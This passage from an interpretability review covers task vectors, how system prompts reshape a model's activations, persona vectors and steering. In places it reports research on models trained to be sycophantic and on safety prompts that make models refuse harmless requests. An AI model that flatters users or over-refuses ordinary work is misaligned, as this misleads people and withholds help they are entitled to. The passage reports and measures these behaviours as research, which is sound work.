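However, adding both vectors also changes the residual stream more than adding one does. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and evaluations, this worked about as well as adding the two different vectors, so part of the gain came from the size of the change. Combining different vectors had a clearer advantage when they tested a vector outside the setting it came from, or chose the best layer for each model. The two vectors probably carry some different information, but the experiment does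 not show how much.

### An instruction vector in a model without instruction tuning

Instruction vectors extracted from base models, which have had no instruction tuning, were weaker. Davidson and colleagues therefore extracted vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. This raised accuracy substantially in three base models, almost to the level reached when the vectors were added to the post-trained versions. In the two smaller Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

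Where the transfer worked, the base model could already carry out the task once it had the right vector, but it couldn't reliably produce that vector from a written instruction. In the OLMo models, instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on human preferences, but barely changed in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Heads that name the task

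A later paper, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict the finding that instructions and examples use mostly different heads. It uses the logit lens to examine what each head writes to the residual stream. This technique applies the model's final output step directly to a head's output, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

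In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 of layer 16 gave its highest scores to "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city" when the prompt was "The capital city of Japan is". Its top words were much the same for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains no word meaning "city", so the head cannot simply be copying the word from the prompt. When the task was to name a product's manufacturer, the same head's top words were variants of "companies".

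Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a given prompt style if, in at least 10% of the prompts of that style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. For country–capital, the list consists of variants of "city" and "capital". Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly.

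These heads also affect the answer. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that specified the task, scaled the average, and patched it into the bare prompt "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of the accuracy depending on the task. Outputs from prompts about Japan's currency did not have this effect, even though the capital and currency tasks share some heads.

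The answer itself comes from separate retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to words such as "Tokyo". When Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer. This may explain why the wording of an instruction matters so much. On one set of antonym questions, accuracy differed by a factor of four between prompts that asked for the same thing. Successful prompts activated more lexical task heads and produced larger outputs from them, and amplifying those outputs made some of the failed prompts work.

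A prompt can also activate the heads for the wrong task. The model completed "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" with "America" instead of the car's manufacturer, Dodge. The Hwasong-6 is a missile, so "North Korea" could be either its maker or its country. Examples like this one weakened the heads for manufacturers and strengthened those for countries. An ambiguous system prompt might fail similarly, although Yang and colleagues did not test one.

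### Why the two findings are compatible

Davidson and colleagues select heads by how much each one raises the probability of the right answer, while Yang and colleagues select them by what their outputs mean. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found little overlap between the top 20 function-vector heads and the lexical task heads.

Both results can be true, because instructions and examples can activate many of the same heads that name the task while relying on mostly different function-vector heads. The results would conflict only if Davidson and colleagues had shown that no common representation exists. They say they cannot show this, only that their methods did not find one.

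It is unclear why the lexical task heads can recover up to 90% of a task's accuracy without ranking among the top function-vector heads. One reason may be that the function-vector score is averaged over tasks, so a head that matters a great deal for capitals but not for plurals or translation scores low. Another may be that Yang and colleagues patched a whole group of heads and amplified their outputs, while the function-vector score tests one head at its normal strength. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head whose role varies by task. Removing it made correct antonyms less likely but had little effect on capitals, and in two rule-based tasks the same head pushed against the right answer.

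Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split without using instructions. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, through English examples, examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. They ranked attention heads by causal effect, and separately by how consistently the heads' outputs grouped prompts by relation across formats. In four models, the two top-20 lists had 0 to 4 heads in common.

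In a test where the model had to find the opposite of "salty", a function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely, because the function vectors had captured the format along with the relation. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, although they generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched.

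This supports the view that a model can hold a general representation of a task separately from the heads that most affect the answer. It also means that a function vector taken from one instruction may include details of its wording or layout, so the vector represents the instruction as given in a certain kind of prompt.

### The vector appears just before the answer

So far, every vector has come from the last token of a short prompt, and most of the answers were a single word, but a system prompt has to influence hundreds of tokens. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines when task vectors form and how long their effect lasts, using Google's Gemma 3 models and later Qwen3.

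The prompts were lists of examples, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. Task vectors taken from the colon just before an answer worked well, and generally improved with more examples. Vectors from the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break before "A", had almost no effect on most tasks. Yet once the model had seen one full example, linear probes could identify the task almost perfectly at all these positions. The model's activations therefore encode the task throughout the prompt, but for most tasks, only the vector from just before an answer can make the model perform it.

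A developer monitoring a model with such a probe might therefore still detect information about the task after the model had stopped acting on it.

Li and colleagues then tested longer answers. When the task was to give the opposites of three words, a single vector at the start was sometimes enough for the model to give all three, though accuracy often fell on the later words. When the answer combined different tasks, such as an antonym followed by something else, the vector usually produced only the first part. Vectors for the later parts formed at the commas just before them, but inserting those vectors did not fully restore the later answers, which suggests that the information was spread over several tokens.

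Task vectors worked poorly for some tasks even when the answer was short. With 32 examples, the models became much better at counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words, but the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) found a similar limit with negated sentences. Vectors for identifying the negating word, such as "not", achieved 80% to 90% accuracy. Vectors for identifying the part of the sentence that the word negates achieved between 0% and 50%, even though the models could handle all the test sentences when given examples.

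### Whether a system prompt can be one vector

None of these studies tried to compress a system prompt with several lasting rules, such as answering in English, never mentioning prices and giving a source after every statistic. These rules apply at different moments, and the one about prices may never come up.

That alone doesn't rule out a single vector. The country–capital vector produces a different answer for each country because the later layers combine it with the rest of the input. A vector for the third rule could likewise have no effect until the model writes a statistic. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add and subtract function vectors to get a vector for a combined task, so several rules might share one vector to some extent.

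In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found that function vectors worked well for precise tasks such as country–capital, but poorly for broad changes of style, such as rewriting a toxic sentence politely. When the goal was to continue a negative sentence in a positive tone, they made the model do worse. Even the 20 most influential heads had little causal effect on these style tasks, so the sum of their outputs carried little information about the task. Vectors built from differences across all layers did better on style, but they were less accurate on precise tasks and more likely to make the text repetitive.

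Rules about tone and manner, which are common in system prompts, may therefore depend on many small contributions. Adding the function vector at two middle layers instead of one improved the style results by up to 21%, which also suggests that intervening at one layer is too narrow.

The findings of Li and colleagues suggest another way a system prompt could work. The attention heads can use its keys and values throughout the conversation, so the model does not need to carry all the rules forward in one vector. It could build a new vector whenever a rule becomes relevant, for example when it has just written a statistic and needs to cite a source. To reproduce this by steering, a developer would have to add the right vector at each of those points. Li and colleagues similarly advise that tasks with several parts may need a new intervention at the start of each.

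## Twenty system prompts in seventeen models: how many layers change

The instructions in the vector experiments were mostly single tasks with one-word answers. System prompts more often set a persona, a format or a limit on what the model may discuss, and these could differ greatly in how much of the model's computation they change. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measures this by counting the layers in which a prompt alters the activations. It concludes that persona prompts reorganise much of the model, while safety prompts are "seen" but not deeply "acted upon".

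Usama and Chang wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and paired each one with 100 general queries covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following. They tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For every query, they compared each layer's activations with and without the system prompt.

### Centred kernel alignment

Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied to the comparison of neural networks. It does not subtract one set of activations from the other. Instead, it compares how the tokens of a text relate to one another in each run:

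1. Put one layer's activations for the *n* tokens of a query into a table *X*, with one row per token. Make a table *Y* in the same way from the run with the other prompt.
2. Subtract from each column its average over the tokens. This is the centring.
3. For each table, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives an *n* × *n* table of how similar each token is to every other token.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two *n* × *n* tables, treating each as one long vector.

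A shorter formula gives the same number:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the tokens relate to each other in the same way in both runs, and lower otherwise.

Suppose a query has three tokens with activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If a system prompt moves only the second token, to (0, −1), CKA falls to 0.75. If the prompt instead adds (5, 5) to all three tokens, every activation changes far more, but CKA stays at exactly 1 because centring removes any shift that all the tokens share.

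*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes that CKA ignores, including rotating all the activations together, scaling them all by the same factor, and adding the same vector to every token. Ignoring these changes is useful for comparing two separately trained networks, whose coordinates are arbitrary. Within one model, later layers respond to particular directions, so the coordinates matter. A steering vector added at every token can change the answer completely while CKA at the layer where it is added remains 1.

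### Penetration depth

Usama and Chang average each layer's CKA over the 100 queries and count the layer as changed if the average is below 0.95. A prompt's penetration depth is the fraction of layers that change:

penetration = (layers with average CKA below 0.95) / (all layers)

To justify the cutoff, they measured CKA under identical prompts, which averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They write that 0.95 is about 300 standard deviations below this average, but their figures give (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003, or about 16. Noise still can't explain a gap that large, so the error does not cast doubt on the layers they count as changed. Some layers they count as unchanged may have changed too, since a CKA of 0.97 is nine standard deviations below the average but adds nothing to penetration.

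CKA also understates small changes. Usama and Chang prove that for a small change, the gap between CKA and 1 is at most proportional to the square of the change's size. Suppose a persona prompt lowers a layer's CKA to 0.90. A second prompt that changes the activations in the same pattern, but at 60% of the strength, would lower it only to about 0.96, because 0.6² × 0.10 = 0.036. Only the first prompt would count as changing the layer by this measure.

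Short texts also push the score up. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random tables with many more columns than rows. For 20 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, an approximation they cite gives 0.995. A corrected version exists, but Usama and Chang give the standard formula. Real activations are not random, and persona prompts did bring many layers below 0.95, so the measure can still detect large changes. But for short texts, a score near 1 is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. A few coordinates with very high variance can also dominate the result, so *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the top five before computing CKA on language models.

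### Persona and format prompts change the most layers

The table gives the average penetration for each category over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | Example | Average penetration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% | 14.2 |
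| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% | 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% | 9.7 |

The safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8, so length does not explain the differences. Among the persona prompts, penetration was highest for the Shakespearean actor (61.2%) and lowest for a kindergarten teacher who explains everything simply (36.2%). Usama and Chang suggest that a prompt changes more layers the further it takes the model from its usual way of writing. Persona prompts also had much higher penetration than safety prompts in the biggest models, with 81.5% against 9.1% in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B.

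Persona and format prompts each differed significantly from both safety and minimal prompts, but safety and minimal prompts did not differ significantly (*p* = 1.000). This does not establish that safety and minimal prompts have the same effect. Five categories make ten pairs, and the usual correction for ten tests multiplies each *p*-value by ten and caps the result at 1, so the uncorrected value could have been anything above 0.1. The category names are also imprecise. One of the four minimal prompts is an empty string, and one of the four safety prompts is "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely."

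### Whether the model acts on a safety prompt

The low figure for safety prompts may reflect the test queries as much as the prompts. A model that perfectly follows a rule against harmful answers should still respond to a request for a fact or a short story much as it would without the rule, whereas a Shakespearean persona changes every answer. Usama and Chang report no results for harmful requests, and the test queries printed in their appendix are ten Python exercises, such as reversing a string.

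The evidence that the model "sees" safety prompts comes from linear probes, which are classifiers trained here to identify which of the five prompt categories produced a given shift. In the 14 smaller models, the probes' accuracy averaged 97.8% and exceeded 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. However, the same 19 prompts appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could have learned to recognise those particular prompts without learning what safety prompts have in common. Testing the probes on prompts left out of training would settle this.

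Usama and Chang interpret high probe accuracy together with high CKA as "encoding without restructuring", meaning that the information is present but the model does not reorganise its computation in response. A prompt that adds nearly the same vector to every token would produce this combination, because the probe would easily detect the vector and CKA's centring would remove it. Steering experiments show that such a vector can still strongly affect the answer. Usama and Chang also tried cosine similarity between the activations, which does respond to a uniform shift, and its correlation with CKA was only 0.03. They treat it as a negative control because it ignores the relations between tokens. CKA agreed almost perfectly (0.99) with Procrustes distance, but this would be evidence against a uniform shift only if they computed the distance without centring the activations.

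To test whether the changed layers affect behaviour, Usama and Chang ran each model with a system prompt on the ten Python exercises and patched five layers, replacing their activations with those from the run without a system prompt. They did this separately for the five layers with the lowest CKA (the most changed) and the five with the highest (the least changed), and measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most-changed layers altered this fraction more than patching the least-changed ones, by a margin of over 0.01. The exception was SmolLM2-1.7B, in which only one of 24 layers fell below the cutoff. In the three largest models, the fraction changed by more than 0.42 with the most-changed layers patched and by less than 0.03 with the least-changed layers patched.

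This supports the idea that the most-changed layers help produce code in the requested form. The control is weak, though, because replacing activations with nearly identical ones is unlikely to have much effect. The test also had no refusals to measure, so it cannot show which layers a safety prompt depends on.

Usama and Chang also compared penetration with behaviour across models. They measured how much a model's answers to the same query overlapped under different prompts, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Models with higher penetration gave more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.761. This correlation compares whole models, so it does not show that a low-penetration prompt has little effect within one model. Even between models, behaviour differed much less than penetration. SmolLM2-1.7B had about a sixteenth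 of OLMo-2-7B's penetration (4.2% against 68.8%) but almost three quarters of the variation in its answers (0.493 against 0.683). Klabunde and colleagues likewise warn that similarity of activations and similarity of outputs need not go together.

### Opposite instructions with the same profile

*The System Prompt Illusion* claims that restrictive and permissive instructions use "identical computational pathways". To test this, Usama and Chang listed every layer's CKA under the restrictive safety prompts, then under the prompt "You have no restrictions." The correlation between the two lists averaged 0.997 across the 14 smaller models and was 0.998 in each of the two largest.

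A high correlation means that CKA rises and falls at the same layers under both kinds of prompt. It does not measure the direction in which the activations moved. For small changes, a shift and its exact opposite have nearly the same CKA score, so two prompts could have matching profiles even if one pushed the model towards refusal and the other pushed it away.

The match may not be specific to safety either. Some layers may react more than others to any short sentence placed before the query. Correlating the safety profile with that of a minimal prompt such as "You are an AI." would be a natural control, but Usama and Chang do not report this correlation. If it were also about 0.997, the result would describe the model's layers and not how it processes safety instructions.

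### Safety prompts with something to refuse

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, had already tested safety prompts on harmful requests. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo generate pairs of questions that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. After filtering and manual checks, they kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. They gave these to eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and sampled 20 answers to each question.

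The prompts often had a large effect. With the standard LLaMA-2 safety prompt, the share of harmful questions that one version of OpenChat answered fell from 58% to 3%, and for one version of Mistral it fell from 27% to 0%. The prompts also caused mistaken refusals. LLaMA-2's own chat model refused 4% of the harmless questions without the prompt and 21% with it.

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a safety prompt helps the model recognise harmful requests or makes it more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. They examined the last layer's activations at the final input token, reduced to the two dimensions with the most variation. Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. The prompts moved the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions, usually towards the region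 where the model refused more often.

To use this finding, Zheng and colleagues replaced the prompt's words with adjustable vectors, which they trained to move harmful questions further in the direction of refusal and harmless ones away from it. On a separate set of harmful requests, compliance fell from 10.3% with the original LLaMA-2 prompt to 1.4% with the trained vectors. This suggests that the shift helps cause the refusals, although the models were small and dated from 2023, and the analysis covered one token at one layer.

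The last token matters because it comes just before the answer, and Li and colleagues found that task vectors had their effect at that position. CKA over a whole query compares all the tokens at once, so a change to only the last token may hardly lower the score.

More recent models also act on safety prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on safe and unsafe requests. They separated the two explanations with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones, and let *z* convert a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

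discriminability *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model's refusals separate safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower *c* means the model refuses more readily. The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that told the model to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 with prompts that told it to answer directly, and all 13 models differed in this direction. With *d*′ fixed at 2.4, close to the average, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on *d*′. The evidence for the three proprietary models is weaker because they answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

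So models do act on safety prompts, mainly by becoming more likely to refuse. Usama and Chang partly allow for this when they note that refusal may need a change along only one direction. But in that case, low penetration does not mean weak control. They use low penetration to explain why safety prompts fail against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), but they did not test any jailbreaks. They also recommend activation steering as a deeper safeguard and predict that it will produce higher penetration than any system prompt, but penetration would be zero at the layer where a steering vector is added to every token.

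### Differences between model families

Penetration varied as much between models as between kinds of prompt, from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Usama and Chang say that each model's figure is an average over all 20 prompts, but the numbers do not fit this. For the 14 smaller models, every figure corresponds to a whole number of layers, such as 22 of 32 for OLMo-2-7B. Their mean is 33%, but it should equal the average of the five categories in the table, which is 27%. Usama and Chang probably averaged CKA over the prompts before counting layers. A few prompts with strong effects could then bring a layer below the cutoff, so 68.8% is not the effect of a typical prompt.

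Uncorrected similarity scores can also make wider models appear to change less. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these scores rise with the number of coordinates relative to the number of samples, even for unrelated data. The paper recommends shuffling the rows of one table many times to find the score expected by chance.

But width cannot account for the main pattern. LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B are almost the same size and have 80 layers each, but penetration was 64.2% in the LLaMA model and 20.1% in the Qwen model. Penetration in the LLaMA family also rose with size, from 35.7% at 3 billion parameters to 64.2% at 70 billion, which is the opposite of what the bias would produce. In the Qwen family it levelled off at about 19% to 20% from 14 billion parameters upwards.

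The models also differed in where the changes occurred. CKA fell most steeply in the first 6% of layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in OLMo-2, Gemma 2 and most of the Qwen models. The affected layers usually formed continuous bands, so a system prompt does not change all layers equally, and in most models it changes more than the first and last few.

Comparisons between prompts within one model are the most reliable of these results, because the queries, width and chat format stay the same. They support the conclusion that a system prompt changes some layers much more than others, and that the amount of change depends on the instruction and the model family.

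## Prompting for sycophancy, or for a different question: the size and shape of the activation shift

Counting changed layers shows how widely a system prompt affects a model, but CKA cannot detect a shift that all tokens share. Two experiments from 2026 measured the shift in activations. One compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without a prompt asking for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. The other asked a model two different questions about the same story or photograph, then looked for the simplest mathematical operation that turns one set of activations into the other.

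### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find a direction in the residual stream for a character trait, using opposing system prompts. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied a version of it to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model:

1. A second language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts. For empathy, one prompt asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
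2. It also writes 40 questions that could bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama answers every question under every prompt, which gives 400 replies. A third model rates how strongly each reply shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers keep replies above 50 from the positive prompts and below 50 from the negative ones.
4. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each reply, then over the replies in each group, and subtract:

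   persona vector = mean activation (trait present) − mean activation (trait absent)

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts persona vectors for 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracts them for 240. The two groups of replies used to compute a persona vector contain different words, so the vector does not isolate the effect of the system prompt.

A persona vector can also measure a system prompt before the model replies. Karny and colleagues took the activation *a* at the prompt's last token and computed how far it extends along the persona vector *b*:

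score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

For each trait, a language model wrote 25 system prompts that asked for five different levels of it. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. For sycophancy it explained a little over half, and for hallucination (making things up) only 34%. A system prompt therefore moves the activations along these directions before the model starts writing.

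The figures somewhat overstate the fit, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The test compares the scores with what each prompt requested, not with how the model behaved.

### The push at each token

Developers usually steer a model with a persona vector by multiplying the vector by a fixed strength and adding the result to the activations at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examines whether a prompt works the same way. The researchers had a model answer a question with an instruction to be sycophantic, then gave it the same question and reply without the instruction. The prompt-induced shift Δ<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two runs' activations at token *i* of the reply, at a given layer. Adding a constant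 vector could reproduce these shifts only if they had the same direction and length at every token.

In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the sycophancy prompt shifted the activations a lot at some tokens and almost not at all at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar variation with other traits and models. The shift was consistently larger at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the reply could turn towards the trait or away from it.

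In one of their examples, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial and asks whether the model agrees. The model answers that it "wholeheartedly" shares the user's sentiments. At the start of that clause, the model could still have disagreed. Once it has written the first part of "wholeheartedly", the prompt has little left to influence. This explanation is plausible, but Heyman and Vandeputte identified the branching points by inspecting replies. A stricter test would check whether Δ<sub>i</sub> is longest where the prompt most changes the next-token probabilities.

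At layer 16, Δ<sub>i</sub> includes everything the prompt has caused in layers 1 to 16, which Heyman and Vandeputte call the accumulated effect. To isolate what one layer adds, they feed layer 16 the activations from the prompted run, but replace those at the instruction's tokens with activations from a run without the instruction. Subtracting the resulting output from the normal prompted output leaves the local effect, which is what layer 16 adds by attending to the instruction.

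Layers that affected many tokens alternated with layers that had almost no local effect except at the first few tokens of the question. Chen and colleagues had already searched for the best layer at which to add each persona vector. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, they chose the last layer with a large local effect or the layer right after it. A single added vector may work best there because the activations already contain most of what the model will take from the instruction.

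### Predicting the strength from the activation

Heyman and Vandeputte built a steering method that keeps a single direction but varies the strength. Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) model changes each activation as follows:

*h*<sub>i</sub>(steered) = *h*<sub>i</sub> + α × max(0, *w* · *h*<sub>i</sub> + *b*) × *z*

Here *z* is the steering vector and α is an overall strength that the developer sets. The vector *w* and the number *b* determine how much of *z* each token receives. If *w* · *h*<sub>i</sub> + *b* is 3 for a token at the start of a sentence and −1 for a token in the middle of a word, then with α = 1 the method adds 3*z* to the first of these tokens and nothing to the second. One reason to expect this to work is that each token's activation also helps determine how much the attention heads read from the instruction.

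They trained *z*, *w* and *b* to make the steered activations match those from the prompted run, at one layer or at all layers together. The training data included only coherent replies that showed the trait, so the method imitates only the prompt's successes.

The table compares it with prompting and with constant vectors. The persona scores, from 0 to 100, are averages for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, with the steering strength set so that steered replies are as coherent as prompted ones. The AxBench benchmark tests 500 concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question.

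| Method | Persona, Llama-3.2-3B | Persona, Llama-3.1-8B | Persona, Qwen2.5-7B | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.896 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
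| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.720 | 1.054 |

PSR at all layers beat prompting in every column. On AxBench, though, it did so by expressing the concept more strongly, and its outputs were somewhat less relevant. In the smaller Gemma model, relevance fell from 1.76 with prompting to 1.43 with PSR.

Varying the strength across tokens helped most with steering at only one layer. With steering at every layer, constant vectors did almost as well, and on Llama-3.2-3B they did better. For personality traits, the number of steered layers mattered more than varying the strength across tokens. One reason may be that the model partly corrects a constant vector. By layer 26, the effect of a constant vector added at layer 16 had begun to resemble the uneven pattern that the prompt produces.

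Tests with format instructions give stronger evidence that the unevenness matters. Given rules such as "use no commas" or "put the reply in quotation marks", Phi-3-mini followed the rule 11.9% of the time without steering. A constant vector at one layer barely changed this, to 11.6%, while PSR at one layer raised it to 62.8%. Both methods were trained to make the correct replies more likely, which worked better for formats than training them to match the activations. A rule about quotation marks applies mainly at the beginning and end of a reply, so a push of equal strength throughout suits it badly.

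Prompting remained better on formats in Gemma-2-9B, the strongest model tested, where it reached 85.7% against 71.9% for the best steering method. Part of this gap arises because one vector for "divide the reply into sections" cannot specify whether to write two sections or three. But when Heyman and Vandeputte removed the instructions that contain such details, prompting still led there, by 85.4% to 78.7%. For several instructions, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that these prompts change the activations along more than one direction.

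### How closely steering imitates a prompt

Similar behaviour doesn't require similar activations, so Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the relative error between the two kinds of change:

error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

A perfect imitation scores 0, and no steering scores 1. The methods that steer at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so their activations were further from the prompted ones than they would have been without steering.

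A constant vector can do worse than no vector. If the prompt's effect has a length of 4 at one token and 0.5 at another, a constant vector of length 2 in the right direction has errors of 0.5 and 3 relative to the effect's length, or 1.75 on average. Using no vector gives an error of 1 at both tokens. In later layers, the errors of the one-layer methods fell below 1.

PSR at all layers came much closer. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the activations it produced were closer to the prompted ones than the activations under two equivalent wordings of the sycophancy instruction were to each other. But the vectors PSR learned at each layer had little in common with the constant vectors trained for the same purpose, even where both methods imitated the prompt well. So a close imitation doesn't show which vectors the model itself adds when it reads the prompt.

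### Two questions about the same story

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied prompts that change which information the model needs. One of their datasets has 1,920 short stories that combine eight topics with eight emotions. They asked both "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" about every story, and recorded the activation at the last input token, just before the answer. They did the same with other texts and with photographs, using three language models and three models that also accept images.

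The difference between the activations for the two questions grew almost steadily with depth. Its length was 1% to 10% of the activation's own length in early layers and about 32% to 100% in the last layers.

To describe the shape of the change, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five kinds of map from the first question's activation *x* to the second question's activation. Each kind includes the previous one as a special case.

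| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | *x* + *b* | Moves every activation by the same vector |
| Rotation with scaling | *b* + *c*(*x* − *a*)*Q* | Rotates or reflects all the activations together and scales them by one factor |
| Axis scaling | *b* + (*x* − *a*)*QD* | Stretches or shrinks each axis separately |
| Affine | *b* + (*x* − *a*)*M* | Mixes the coordinates in any linear way |
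| Nonlinear | *b* + *g*(*x* − *a*) | Bends the space, using a small neural network *g* |

Four stories in two dimensions show why a translation may not be enough. The first coordinate represents the topic and the second the emotion. A joyful career story is at (4, 1), a sad career story at (4, −1), a joyful family story at (−4, 1) and a sad family story at (−4, −1). The joyful career story is 2 units from the sad career story and 8 from the joyful family story. This arrangement suits the question about topics because stories on the same topic are close together, and no translation or rotation changes these distances. An axis scaling that divides the first coordinate by 4 and multiplies the second by 4 swaps the two distances, so that stories with the same emotion are close together instead. If the directions to stretch don't line up with the axes, an affine map is needed.

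Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the stories or images and tested it on the rest. They measured how much of the squared difference between the two questions it removed:

explained share = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without any map)

Translation explained the most, especially in early layers. The affine map added the second most, followed by rotation with scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map each added little. The more complex maps contributed mainly in the middle and late layers. This ranking held for all six types of question pair, although translation explained less in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, an older model without instruction tuning, than in those of Llama and Qwen.

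Translation accounts for a large share of the change but may not account for an equally large share of the prompt's influence on the answer. Two questions differ in wording as well as meaning, and any difference that affects every story equally counts as translation, whether or not the model uses it. An experimenter has to intervene to find out which part of the change affects the answer.

### Replacing the activation with its mapped version

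In the causal test, Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave a model the first question, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. They checked whether the mapped activations were grouped as the second question requires, for instance by emotion, and whether the model answered the second question correctly.

The affine map was the first to nearly recover the grouping. The nonlinear map did better, but by less than the affine map improved on axis scaling. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling could not have recovered the grouping, because they leave the relative distances between activations unchanged. The evidence for an affine change is therefore that the affine map did better than axis scaling. The result also implies that the last token's activation already contained information about each story's emotion when the question was about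 the topic, because the map had no other input from the story.

The answers improved more gradually. Translation alone often changed what the model wrote, and each more complex map brought its answers closer to those for the second question. The paper prints examples from LLaVA-OneVision, a model that accepts images. When shown a photograph and asked for the capital of France, it answered "Paris". The table shows its answers for seven photographs after the researchers mapped the activation towards the question "How many people are in this image?" The last column shows its answers when they inserted the real activation from the counting question.

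| Photograph | Translation | Rotation with scaling | Affine | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two | two | two | two |
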